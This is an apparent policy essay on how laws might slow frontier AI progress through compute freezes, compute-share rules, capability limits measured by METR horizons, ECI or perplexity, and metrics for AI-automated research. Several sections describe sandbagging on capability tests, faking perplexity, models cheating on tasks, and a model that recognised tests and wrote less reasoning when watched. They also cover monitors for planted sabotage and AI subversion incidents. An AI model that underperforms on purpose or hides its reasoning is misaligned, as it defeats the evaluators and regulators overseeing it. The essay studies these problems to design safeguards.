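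Distillation is harder to handle because the knowledge in a distilled model comes from compute used to train another model. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the European guidelines include the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. An earlier text published by the New York State Senate covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. Neither the definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) nor California's definition has such a clause. A company could therefore distil a model trained with well over 10^26 operations into one trained with far fewer, and it would be unclear whether either state's law covered the result.

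### What a compute freeze would leave

A compute threshold becomes a limit on the speed of AI progress if the law forbids developers from crossing it. If, from today, no training run could use more compute than the largest one so far, how much would progress at the frontier slow?

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of four- to fivefold, and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so that each part's contribution is visible:

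ln 13.5 = ln 4.5 + ln 3, or 2.60 = 1.50 + 1.10

The freeze removes computing power's contribution of 1.50 to the annual logarithmic growth rate of effective compute and leaves the 1.10 from efficiency. Effective compute then grows at 1.10 / 2.60, or about 42%, of its former rate. If efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold, the remaining share is ln 6 / ln 27, or about 54%.

| | Efficiency grows 3x a year | Efficiency grows 6x a year |
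|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of effective compute before the freeze | 13.5x | 27x |
| Yearly growth after the freeze | 3x | 6x |
| Share of the former rate that remains | 42% | 54% |
| Time for a thousandfold gain before the freeze | 2.7 years | 2.1 years |
| Time for a thousandfold gain after the freeze | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

A complete halt to the growth of training runs would thus roughly halve the growth rate of effective compute. The delay depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. A thousandfold gain arrives 3.6 years later if efficiency grows threefold a year, but only 1.8 years later if it grows sixfold. The same percentages apply to capability if each multiplication of effective compute by a given factor adds the same amount of capability, which is an assumption made for convenience. The catch-up figures do not belong in this formula because the leaders do not improve their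 methods that fast. Using them would put the remaining growth rate at 65% to 73% of the former rate.

The calculation also assumes that the freeze would not change how fast algorithms improve. That is doubtful, because algorithmic research needs compute. Researchers find better methods by training many models with small variations, and the benefits of some methods appear only in large experiments. The effect of a freeze therefore depends on which compute the law freezes.

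If the law freezes all the compute that companies use for research and training, experiments stop growing too. Suppose this halves the logarithm of the efficiency gain, so that efficiency grows 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold. Effective compute then grows at only 21% of its former rate. If the law caps only the largest single run, companies can keep buying chips and use them for more experiments, or to run AI systems that do research. If efficiency then grows 5.2-fold a year, effective compute grows at 63% of its former rate. Both efficiency growth rates are invented, but a newspaper could call either policy a "compute freeze", and the second would leave three times as much progress as the first.

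This uncertainty matters most to people who fear an explosion in software progress. Limits on research compute would slow that progress considerably if experiments are a serious bottleneck, as Davidson thought possible. But if automated researchers can find better algorithms without many large experiments, an explosion is more likely and the limits would do less to prevent it.

### Limiting shares of compute

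AI Futures Project proposes to limit how companies divide their compute, not how much they have in total. A frontier company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. At most 5% would remain for improving capabilities, including training, experiments and the AI systems that help with research. Because the 5% limit covers all of these, a company could not evade it by replacing one large training run with many small experiments. The company could also keep earning revenue from most of its chips, which makes the rule less burdensome than an order to leave them idle.

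A company with a million chips might use 600,000 of them for research and training. Under the rule, it may use 50,000 for capabilities, a twelfth as many. However, some safety research also improves capabilities. AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that the safety share helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so five chips of published safety research are worth one chip of capabilities research. On that assumption, the company has the equivalent of 100,000 chips for capabilities, a sixth of the original 600,000.

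A fixed share grows with the total, so this cut is temporary. If the company doubles its stock of chips every year, its 5% share reaches the original 600,000 chips after 3.6 years, or after 2.6 years if the help from safety research is counted. The fixed share therefore acts as a large one-off reduction, after which research compute grows as fast as the company's data centres. A drafter who wants the limit to last has to add an absolute ceiling, unless the government keeps adjusting the shares to measured capability.

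The strictest limit would require a company to use 100% of its compute for customers, which amounts to a pause in frontier training. AI Futures Project suggests this as a stopgap because it needs little preparation, although it might be better to go straight to the 70% rule if catastrophic capabilities still seem far enough away. The group is confident that aggressive limits would be worthwhile once AI fully automates coding, but its members disagree about whether to impose them today. For now, it recommends a trial in which companies devote 5% to 20% of their compute to published safety research.

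### Why publish the safety research?

A rule that reserves compute for safety has to stop companies from relabelling other work as safety research. The two kinds of work overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, and it also improves the product. Companies know far more than regulators about the purpose of their experiments, so a regulator who had to judge each project would often lose disputes with them.

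AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the research they do with their safety share of compute. An auditor would then mostly need to check whether the company had published the work, which is much easier than deciding what the work was for. A company that used its safety share for capabilities research would pay for all the compute and then give the results to its competitors.

However, publication can make the research less useful. A company would not want to use its best models and code in experiments if it had to reveal them, so its safety researchers might study systems unlike the ones that pose the danger. As a compromise, the group proposes that the company publish the results of everything it ran on the safety share, and all the code apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for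 permission to withhold more. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure any progress in capabilities was published. The safety share would start at about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies effectively spent it all on capabilities, and rise to about 25% once the arrangement produced safety results without much capabilities progress. Companies could also donate the compute to safety nonprofits.

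Publishing a discovery removes one company's advantage over its competitors, but the discovery can still advance the frontier. If a safety project happens to find a training method that is twice as efficient, every developer can use it, including those in countries without the rule. As an alternative to publication, the group considers having auditors verify that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company's frontier models could gain from it. This would keep discoveries secret, but it would require the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

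### Enforcement and evasion

Auditors would need to be independent and have employee-level access to the companies. Their main task would be to check that the compute a company reports as serving customers actually serves them. AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with whistleblowers and legal protection for them might be enough if the penalties for cheating were harsh. Devices that monitor traffic between chips could provide stronger evidence, but a crude version might expose customers' private data.

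The easiest way for a company to get around the rule is to stockpile training data before the limits take effect. It can use its chips to generate synthetic data, or to have models attempt and grade millions of tasks, and then train on the results later. Suppose that generating and grading the attempts takes 80% of the compute in a reinforcement-learning run. A company that has already stored the graded attempts needs only a fifth as much compute for the run, so it can do five times as much training with its 5% share. The advantage shrinks as the new model improves beyond the older one that made the attempts, but it could last through the first months of the rule. The problem is worse if a law takes effect long after it passes. AI Futures Project lists this stockpiling among the biggest pitfalls of a full pause and offers no specific remedy. One possible remedy is to treat synthetic data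 as the AI Act's recitals do, and count the compute that produced it toward the capabilities share when the company trains on it.

A developer could also get around the limit through its customers. An outside company could pay to have the developer's model solve a large set of programming problems, select the best solutions, and sell them back to the developer. The developer would report the compute as customer service and receive training data in return. It could also get training data without an accomplice by training on records of its customers' conversations. To prevent this, the group would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customer data or any other data saved while serving customers. Auditors would then have to trace the sources of training data as well as count chips.

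A share rule must also define the total. A company might rent chips through an affiliate, or place a research team in a separate firm too small for the rule to cover. California and New York already add affiliates' revenue to a developer's own, and a compute rule could do the same with chips.

No audit of chips would capture improvements in how well companies use them. Engineers could still find ways to run models faster during a pause or under the 70% rule. If they doubled the speed, the chips in the capabilities share would generate twice as many attempts for reinforcement learning, but the company's reported shares would not change.

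## Measuring and limiting capability

A limit on measured capability would cover gains that an audit of chips misses, because better algorithms, more efficient use of chips and longer reasoning all improve a model's test results. But capability has no natural unit like the FLOP, so researchers have to construct one. The three units that matter most to the proposals of 2026 imply quite different speeds of progress.

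### Time horizons

METR expresses a model's capability as a length of human working time. It collects tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has skilled people do them to find out how long they take. For tasks that nobody has timed, it estimates. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% success for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In simplified form, the curve is

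p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore only one hour, so a rule that uses time horizons has to state the success rate. The four hours describe how hard the tasks are for people. The model may finish them in minutes, and the figure doesn't show how long it can work unattended.

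METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives three doubling times for the horizon of frontier models. The last column converts each into annual growth.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17x |

All three correctly describe the same series of models. A government that wanted to halve the pace seen since 2024 would aim for a doubling time of 178 days, which is still faster growth than the average since 2019. The values themselves also change. In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations and lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

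The method gives unreliable estimates when a model succeeds at nearly every task in the test suite. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has few tasks that long. Suppose there were five 16-hour tasks and the model solved four of them. With b at 1, a curve through that 80% success rate puts the horizon at 64 hours. One more failure would lower the success rate to 60% and the horizon to 24 hours. Longer tasks would help, but people have to do them first to measure how long they take. Timing three people on each of twenty 100-hour tasks takes 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work.

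Cheating also makes the horizon hard to measure. In June 2026, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust. They differ so much because the scoring can move a success rate across the 50% threshold that defines the horizon. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks of a given length without cheating, fails 30 and cheats on 30, its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if METR drops those attempts, and 70% if they count as successes.

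A rule based on the horizon would inherit this uncertainty. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests halting when METR's 50% horizon passes two months, roughly what a good researcher needs to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It assumes a doubling time of about 3.5 months and estimates that the world would have roughly two years to prepare. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours. At that doubling time, the frontier would reach 350 hours in 17 months starting from GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest figure, eight months from the middle figure, and six weeks at most from the highest. If "two months" means calendar time, or about 1,460 hours, each wait is seven months longer.

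### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and it is informative only while some models fail. That period is getting shorter. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated. A legal limit set as a Tier 4 score would have become useless in 14 months.

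The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Its statistical model gives every AI model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer fits all the values together so that the expected scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Models tested on several benchmarks link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones. Suppose a is 0.2 on two benchmarks. On the older one, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, which puts B ten points above A. On the newer one, B scores 50% and model C scores 88%, which puts C ten points above B. C is therefore 20 points above A, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark. The position of zero and the size of a point are conventions, as with temperature.

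Epoch AI finds that the frontier on this scale has risen linearly by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. The ECI score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

Linear growth on the ECI can describe the same progress as exponential growth in the time horizon. If the horizon doubles with every 3.4 points, the current rate of 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling time of 89 days. The choice of measure therefore affects how strict a limit sounds. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, but it didn't specify a unit. If the unit were ECI points, a limit of 7 points a year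 would halve the current rate, but the horizon would still roughly quadruple every year under the same assumption.

A rule that limits a model's ECI score also has to account for the score's margin of error. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has an estimated score of 144.6, with a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3, and OpenAI's o3 has an estimated score of 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Under a limit of 146, Gemini would pass and o3 would fail if the rule used the estimates, but both would fail if it used the upper ends of the intervals, and both would pass if it used the lower ends. The rule therefore has to specify which number counts. It also has to specify an edition of the index, because Epoch recalculates old scores as results come in. OpenAI's o1, for example, scores 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one.

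### Perplexity

To measure perplexity, an evaluator runs the model through a text that was not in its training data and records the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Suppose these probabilities are 50%, 25%, 80% and 40% for four tokens. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92. The average, 0.80, is the log-perplexity, which developers also call the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, here about 2.2. This means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

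In November 2026, OpenAI published its own results, which companies usually keep as trade secrets, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In it, Pachocki links the levels to new abilities. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's internal code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The middle column converts each level into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is customary.

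| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Model and abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | above 45% | recent models: transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | an unnamed model: groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | future models: further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

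Progress looks different again when measured by perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's models barely improved on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Perplexity then fell steeply in 2026. During the earlier flat period, OpenAI's best ECI score rose by ten points in the seven months from o1-mini to o3. Those gains came from reinforcement learning and reasoning, which perplexity doesn't measure. A perplexity limit written in early 2024 would have missed most of the progress of the next two years.

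The shape of the curve may be partly an artefact. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, has raised this concern, and thezvi thinks it is possible but unlikely. OpenAI concedes that it has little text that it is sure was not in the training data. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for that.

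Comparing models from different companies is even harder. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, with permission and with the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, called this a special case and suggested that companies might need to report bits per byte instead. That measure divides the total error by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The two models in the earlier example had the same total error of 900 units but different numbers of tokens. If their text is 4,000 bytes long, both score 0.32 bits per byte.

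Another problem with bits per byte is that the score depends on the choice of text. A company that trains heavily on code will look better on OpenAI's code test than one that trains mostly on prose. Pachocki warns that the test is a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. A shared limit would need a shared set of texts, varied enough that no company's training mix gave it an advantage and kept secret so that nobody could train on them.

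### Three proposals for a limit

Pachocki published his proposal on 22 November 2026. He thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better pretraining, so perplexity will stay informative after today's benchmarks saturate. He fears that as soon as 2027, AI systems could produce many advances in pretraining in a short time, much as OpenAI's models recently did in mathematics, and that work on alignment and monitoring will not keep up. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and to probe the safety cases for such models, before anyone uses them. He also wants developers to adopt the common limits described earlier, which they would not cross until they had reached a safety milestone.

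The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that the chief scientist did not specify the first limit or when it might take effect. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made the idea of limits company policy, with a series of capability thresholds measured by perplexity and other evaluations. The condition for passing the first threshold would concern monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

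A complete version might read: "No company may train a base model below 0.70 on the reference texts until independent testers confirm that its monitor catches 95 of 100 planted acts of sabotage." The figures are invented, but such a rule needs a value for each, along with the reference texts and a set of sabotage attempts that companies haven't seen.

Amodei's fifth principle for legislation is the rule described earlier, which would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. According to *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, he prefers this rule to a cap on research compute because it gives companies a direct incentive to make models safer, whereas a cap only slows them down.

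Suppose an agency decides that any model able to take control of half of a set of simulated company networks may run only under a monitor that catches 95% of break-in attempts. A company with such a model has a monitor that catches 80%. The rule gives the company an incentive to improve the monitor, since it could then keep the model. A cap on compute would not, because it would apply however good the monitor was.

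Amodei's approach extends a change that Anthropic had already planned. In June 2026, the company published a framework for regulating developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic wanted to eventually replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds, because dangerous models will probably need less compute over time. Anthropic has still not chosen a measure, and thezvi complains that it prefers tests of capability to perplexity but has not named a concrete alternative.

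AI Futures Project would use measured capability to adjust its compute shares. Auditors would see the test results of every internal model, and the government would track the frontier with an index like the ECI. The group would add private benchmarks, whose questions the companies never see, and might give more weight to risky abilities such as automating AI research. An error in the index would do less damage here than under a fixed limit. A reading three points too high would tighten the share for a few months, whereas under a fixed limit it might block a model that was within the rules.

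### How well the scores track danger

Perplexity has fallen as dangerous abilities have appeared, but nobody has shown that a particular level of perplexity brings a particular ability. Pachocki concedes that it was far from clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted it. thezvi accepts that perplexity and mathematical ability improved together, but he asks how strong the connection is, since nearly everything about AI improves over time. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy.

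Two models with the same perplexity can also differ greatly in how dangerous they are. The figures for Microsoft's and OpenAI's base models are similar, but they don't reflect what either company did after pretraining. One company could sell its base model as a text predictor, while another could use months of reinforcement learning to turn an equally good one into an autonomous hacker. A small model that specialises in biology might be dangerous even though it predicts computer code badly.

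It is also unclear how much capability lies between two levels of perplexity. No model can reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows how low the floor is. Suppose log-perplexity follows the scaling law

L = E + k × C^(−0.1)

where L is the log-perplexity, E is the floor, C is effective compute, and k is a constant. The exponent is chosen for illustration. If the floor is 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes 14 times as much effective compute. If it is 0.60, the same step takes 110 times as much. With effective compute growing 13.5-fold a year, the first case would take one year and the second nearly two. A first limit of 0.70 could therefore allow either a moderate advance or a very large one, and the agreement's drafters would not know which. Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of his measure and expects that, near the floor, small improvements will correspond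 to larger leaps in intelligence.

Even so, perplexity has an important advantage over training compute because it also reflects gains in algorithmic efficiency. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus doubts that perplexity is exactly the right basis for pacing, but prefers it to compute alone because much of the acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. If a new algorithm reaches the same perplexity with a tenth of the operations, the training run would still reach a perplexity limit even though it may fall below a compute threshold.

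Amodei's thresholds could be much closer to the danger, since an agency could test directly for the ability it fears. But it would need a separate test for each danger, and it can test only for dangers someone has thought of. Pachocki says that people may not be testing today for the abilities that will appear at 0.70. A general measure at least shows that models have reached an unfamiliar level of capability. A policy could combine the two approaches by using a general measure to determine when a developer must stop and test, and specific tests to determine whether it may continue. OpenAI's plan to use perplexity alongside other evaluations would allow this.

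The ECI lies between the two. It reflects gains from reasoning and reinforcement learning, but it averages over many abilities. If a developer improves a model's hacking a great deal and its general knowledge slightly, the index may rise by only a point or two. A regulator who cares mostly about hacking would need an index built from hacking tests. That index would use fewer benchmarks, so its margin of error would be wider.

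### Knowing the level before training

A rule that forbids training a model above some capability level works best if the developer can predict the level before training starts. Perplexity is the easiest of the three measures to predict. Developers train a series of small models, fit a scaling law to their losses and extrapolate to the large one. They can also measure perplexity throughout pretraining. A company with a limit of 0.70 could check every few days and stop at 0.71.

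A developer cannot stop so precisely at a time horizon or an ECI score. A half-trained base model performs poorly on most benchmarks until further training teaches it to follow instructions and use tools, so the developer learns the final score late. Scores also jump from one model to the next. OpenAI's o1 scored six ECI points more than o1-mini, released three months earlier, a gain that takes the frontier five months on average. A company five points below a limit could easily overshoot it with its next model, even if it intended to comply.

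Amodei's agency could block training as well as deployment, so it would have to work with forecasts of dangerous abilities, which are much less reliable than forecasts of perplexity. It could approve training in stages. The company would train up to an agreed checkpoint, prepare a copy for testing, have outside testers examine it, and continue only if the result was acceptable. Each stage takes time and compute, because the copy has to go through some of the later training before its scores are very informative. Four two-week pauses would add eight weeks to the training run.

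The rule must also say what happens to a finished model that exceeds the limit. If the company may keep it, thieves can still steal it, and staff may be tempted to use it. If the company must delete it, an honest mistake could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the company would have a strong reason to prevent accurate measurement of the model. A drafter could soften the deletion requirement by letting the company store the weights offline, under an auditor's control, until it met the safety condition.

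### Deliberate underperformance

Under a capability limit, companies would want low test scores instead of the high ones they now advertise. AI Futures Project expects that some might make their models deliberately underperform on tests of AI research, a practice called sandbagging. A company could train a model to fail at certain kinds of tasks, or test it with poor instructions, too few tools or too little time to reason. A rule should therefore specify how much computing power a model may use on each task and let the testers improve the instructions.

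A company that reports its own figures can easily falsify perplexity. It could blend each of the model's predictions with random guessing, giving the model 90% of the weight. This would lower the probability of each correct token by about a tenth, which adds 0.105 to the log-perplexity. A model at 0.76 would then appear to be at about 0.87, close to GPT-4, even though it still ranks the possible next tokens in the same order and works as well as before. An auditor would need access to the weights, not just the results, to run the model without the blending and find the true figure.

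Private benchmarks make this kind of cheating harder, because the company cannot train its model to fail specific questions it has never seen. It could still train the model to do badly at a whole category, such as designing experiments. To detect this, AI Futures Project suggests fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks. A short period of training restores a suppressed ability, but a model that lacks the ability learns slowly. Suppose two models score 20% on a set of research tasks. After training on a few hundred solved examples, one scores 28% and the other 75%. The second model almost certainly already had the skill. The method works only if the auditors can train the model themselves and have, for comparison, a model of similar size that wasn't trained to underperform.

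The group also suggests having AI systems read the company's research records for signs that staff trained a model to underperform. To evade this check, a company would have to keep the relevant instructions, code and training data out of its records, which is difficult when dozens of people are involved.

A model might also underperform without anyone at the company wanting it to. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that outside testers found GPT-6 Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time. When they told the model that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. A model that recognises tests could hold back on tests of ability, though these findings don't show that Astra did. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Fine-tuning helps with this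 kind of underperformance too, because it rewards the model for succeeding and so discourages deliberate failure.

Deliberate underperformance by a model probably distorts perplexity less than it distorts scores on capability tests. Evaluators calculate perplexity from the probabilities that a base model assigns to ordinary text, before reinforcement learning has taught the model to pursue goals in tests. Pretraining would also have removed any tendency to predict badly on purpose, because that tendency would have raised the model's error.

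A simple way for regulators to check a released model is to buy access under an ordinary customer's name, run the same kinds of tests and compare the results with the official ones. A company that made its model look weak in the official tests would struggle to sell it if it were equally weak in daily use. Models that a company keeps for its own researchers have no outside customers, so an auditor has to work inside the company to check them.

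## Measuring and limiting AI's role in AI research

A cap on computing power, or a capability limit that officials review once a year, works as intended only while progress continues at roughly its past speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff, concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty.

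An acceleration like this undermines limits based on older trends. Suppose an agency expects the frontier to gain 14 ECI points a year and leaves that much room below a dangerous level until its next annual review. At 1.9 times the expected speed, developers use up the room in a little over six months. A freeze on training compute loses even more of its effect. In the earlier example, effective compute still grew at about 42% of its former rate under the freeze. If AI doubles the speed of efficiency research, so that efficiency grows ninefold a year instead of threefold, that figure rises to 84%. The alternative is to address the cause of the acceleration by limiting what AI systems may do in AI research.

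### The loop and its bottlenecks

Better models speed up research, which produces the next models sooner. Whether each round of improvement takes less time than the last depends on how much an improvement speeds up research and how much harder the next one is to find. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 12 months, and every doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each doubling also requires 1.2 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 12 × 1.2 / 1.5 = 9.6 months and the third takes 7.7. If each requires 1.8 times as much research, the second takes 14.4 months and the third takes 17.3, so progress slows even though AI does more and more of the work.

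Bottlenecks limit how much a better model speeds up research. A ten-day project might involve four days of writing code, four of running experiments and two of human review and decisions. AI that writes the code instantly cuts the project to six days, making it about 1.7 times as fast, and further gains in coding cannot shorten it. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. To go faster, the company has to run experiments more quickly or spend less time on review and decisions.

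The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into this limit. Human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code. An automated reviewer now checks every change before it enters the company's code, and Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat site. But a company that drops human review to save time is less likely to notice when a model has sabotaged an experiment.

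Chips are harder to do without, but METR saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiments or data would be a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months. Its researchers changed their minds about particular bottlenecks several times as they learnt more, and are not confident in the result. Outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, which thezvi regrets in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

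### Fourteen metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how fast AI improves as a result, and whether people can still oversee the work. The last column of the table shows who could supply the figures.

| Metric | What it helps to show | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research skills | how much of the work AI could do | companies, outside testers |
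| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | whether people still improve the result | companies, research organisations |
| Staged sabotage by an AI under instructions | how often the company's monitoring catches it | companies |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | how much oversight the models need | companies, outside testers |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | speed of progress, whatever its cause | companies, outside estimates |
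| Staff surveys | how much faster people think they work | companies |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | AI's influence on, say, starting a training run | companies |
| Researchers' use of time | a shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | companies |
| Defects in AI-produced work | how many errors get past review | companies |
| Subversion incidents | attempts by AI to sabotage real research or hide misbehaviour | companies |
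| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | whether fewer people are enough, and how many remain to oversee AI | companies, partly public sources |
| Division of compute between activities | whether more chips run AI researchers | companies, outside estimates |
| Capital share of research spending | a shift in spending from people to chips | companies |
| Permission lists | what AI may do without human approval | companies |

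The capital share is the cost of compute as a percentage of all spending on AI research. A company that spends $6 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff has a capital share of 75%. If its compute bill rises to $18 billion while its payroll stays the same, the share rises to 90%. The increase could mean that AI systems now do work that would otherwise have required more staff. It could also mean that chips became more expensive or that the company trained a larger model. How the company divides its compute between uses helps distinguish these cases, because only the first requires many more chips for running AI systems that do research.

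To measure researchers' time, the company would install software that sorts what is on their screens into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, prompting an AI and reviewing its output. A shift from coding and experiment design to prompting and reviewing would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss ideas that people have away from their desks and the extra effort that an hour of checking may take. Headcount is a slower signal because AI makes each remaining human contribution more valuable until it can replace people completely, so a company might hire more researchers up to that point.

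For each subversion incident, the company would record what the AI tried to do, how it was detected, how much damage it did or could have done, and whether the AI seemed to pursue a goal or had merely misunderstood its instructions. The count is difficult to interpret because a company that improves its monitoring may catch 40 attempts instead of 10 even if its models are no worse than before. A law that punished high counts would therefore also punish companies for monitoring more closely. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report this metric to governments in confidence, along with AI's part in important decisions, the division of compute and the capital share. Governments could publish totals for the whole industry.

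Several of these metrics could also show whether AI helps safety researchers as much as it helps capabilities researchers, the comparison that matters most for the gap between safety and capabilities. Chan and colleagues give a reason to expect that it helps safety researchers less: safety is harder to measure, and a model that hides its misbehaviour may make a failed method look successful.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, has found that evidence on AI research automation currently depends on what companies choose to disclose. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic, but only at the company's invitation, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development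 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason to keep those details from the public, but not from a regulator.

### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic has disclosed more about its use of AI in research than most companies have, but its figures differ so much that readers could use them to support very different conclusions.

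| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| over 80% | share of the code merged into Anthropic's systems that Claude wrote | May 2026 |
| 8 times | code that a typical engineer merges per day, compared with 2024 | second quarter of 2026 |
| 4 times | median estimate by 130 research staff of their output with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | published June 2026 |
| 12 times | average estimate by staff who use the newest internal model, from informal polls | October 2026 |
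| 26% | share of AI research work that Claude "leads", up from under 1% in February | August 2026 |
| 1.9 times | growth of test scores since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | October 2026 |

All six can be true at once, because they measure different stages between writing a line of code and having a better model. The share of code that Claude wrote doesn't measure how much time anyone saved. If engineers spent as long instructing and correcting Claude as they used to spend programming, Claude could write all the code without speeding anything up.

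The volume of code is more informative, although people disagree about how much. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week programming, and Claude cuts those 20 hours to 2.5. The same work now takes 22.5 hours, which makes the researcher about 1.8 times as fast. If each result still needs as much code as before, the researcher merges only 1.8 times as much code. To merge eight times as much, engineers must be writing code they would once have skipped, such as extra tests, more variants of an experiment, or tools that nobody had time to build. Some of the code may also be longer than necessary.

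In a note on the eightfold figure, Thomas Kwa of METR assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Under that assumption, he finds that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output in every standard economic model he tried (Kwa 2026). In a simple model, output is the amount of code raised to the power a, multiplied by the amount of other work raised to the power 1 − a. With eight times the code and no change in other work, output rises by a factor of 8^(1/3) = 2 if a is one third, and by a factor of 2.8 if a is one half. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and his conclusion. If most of the additional code is worth little, eight is too large a multiplier for code in this calculation.

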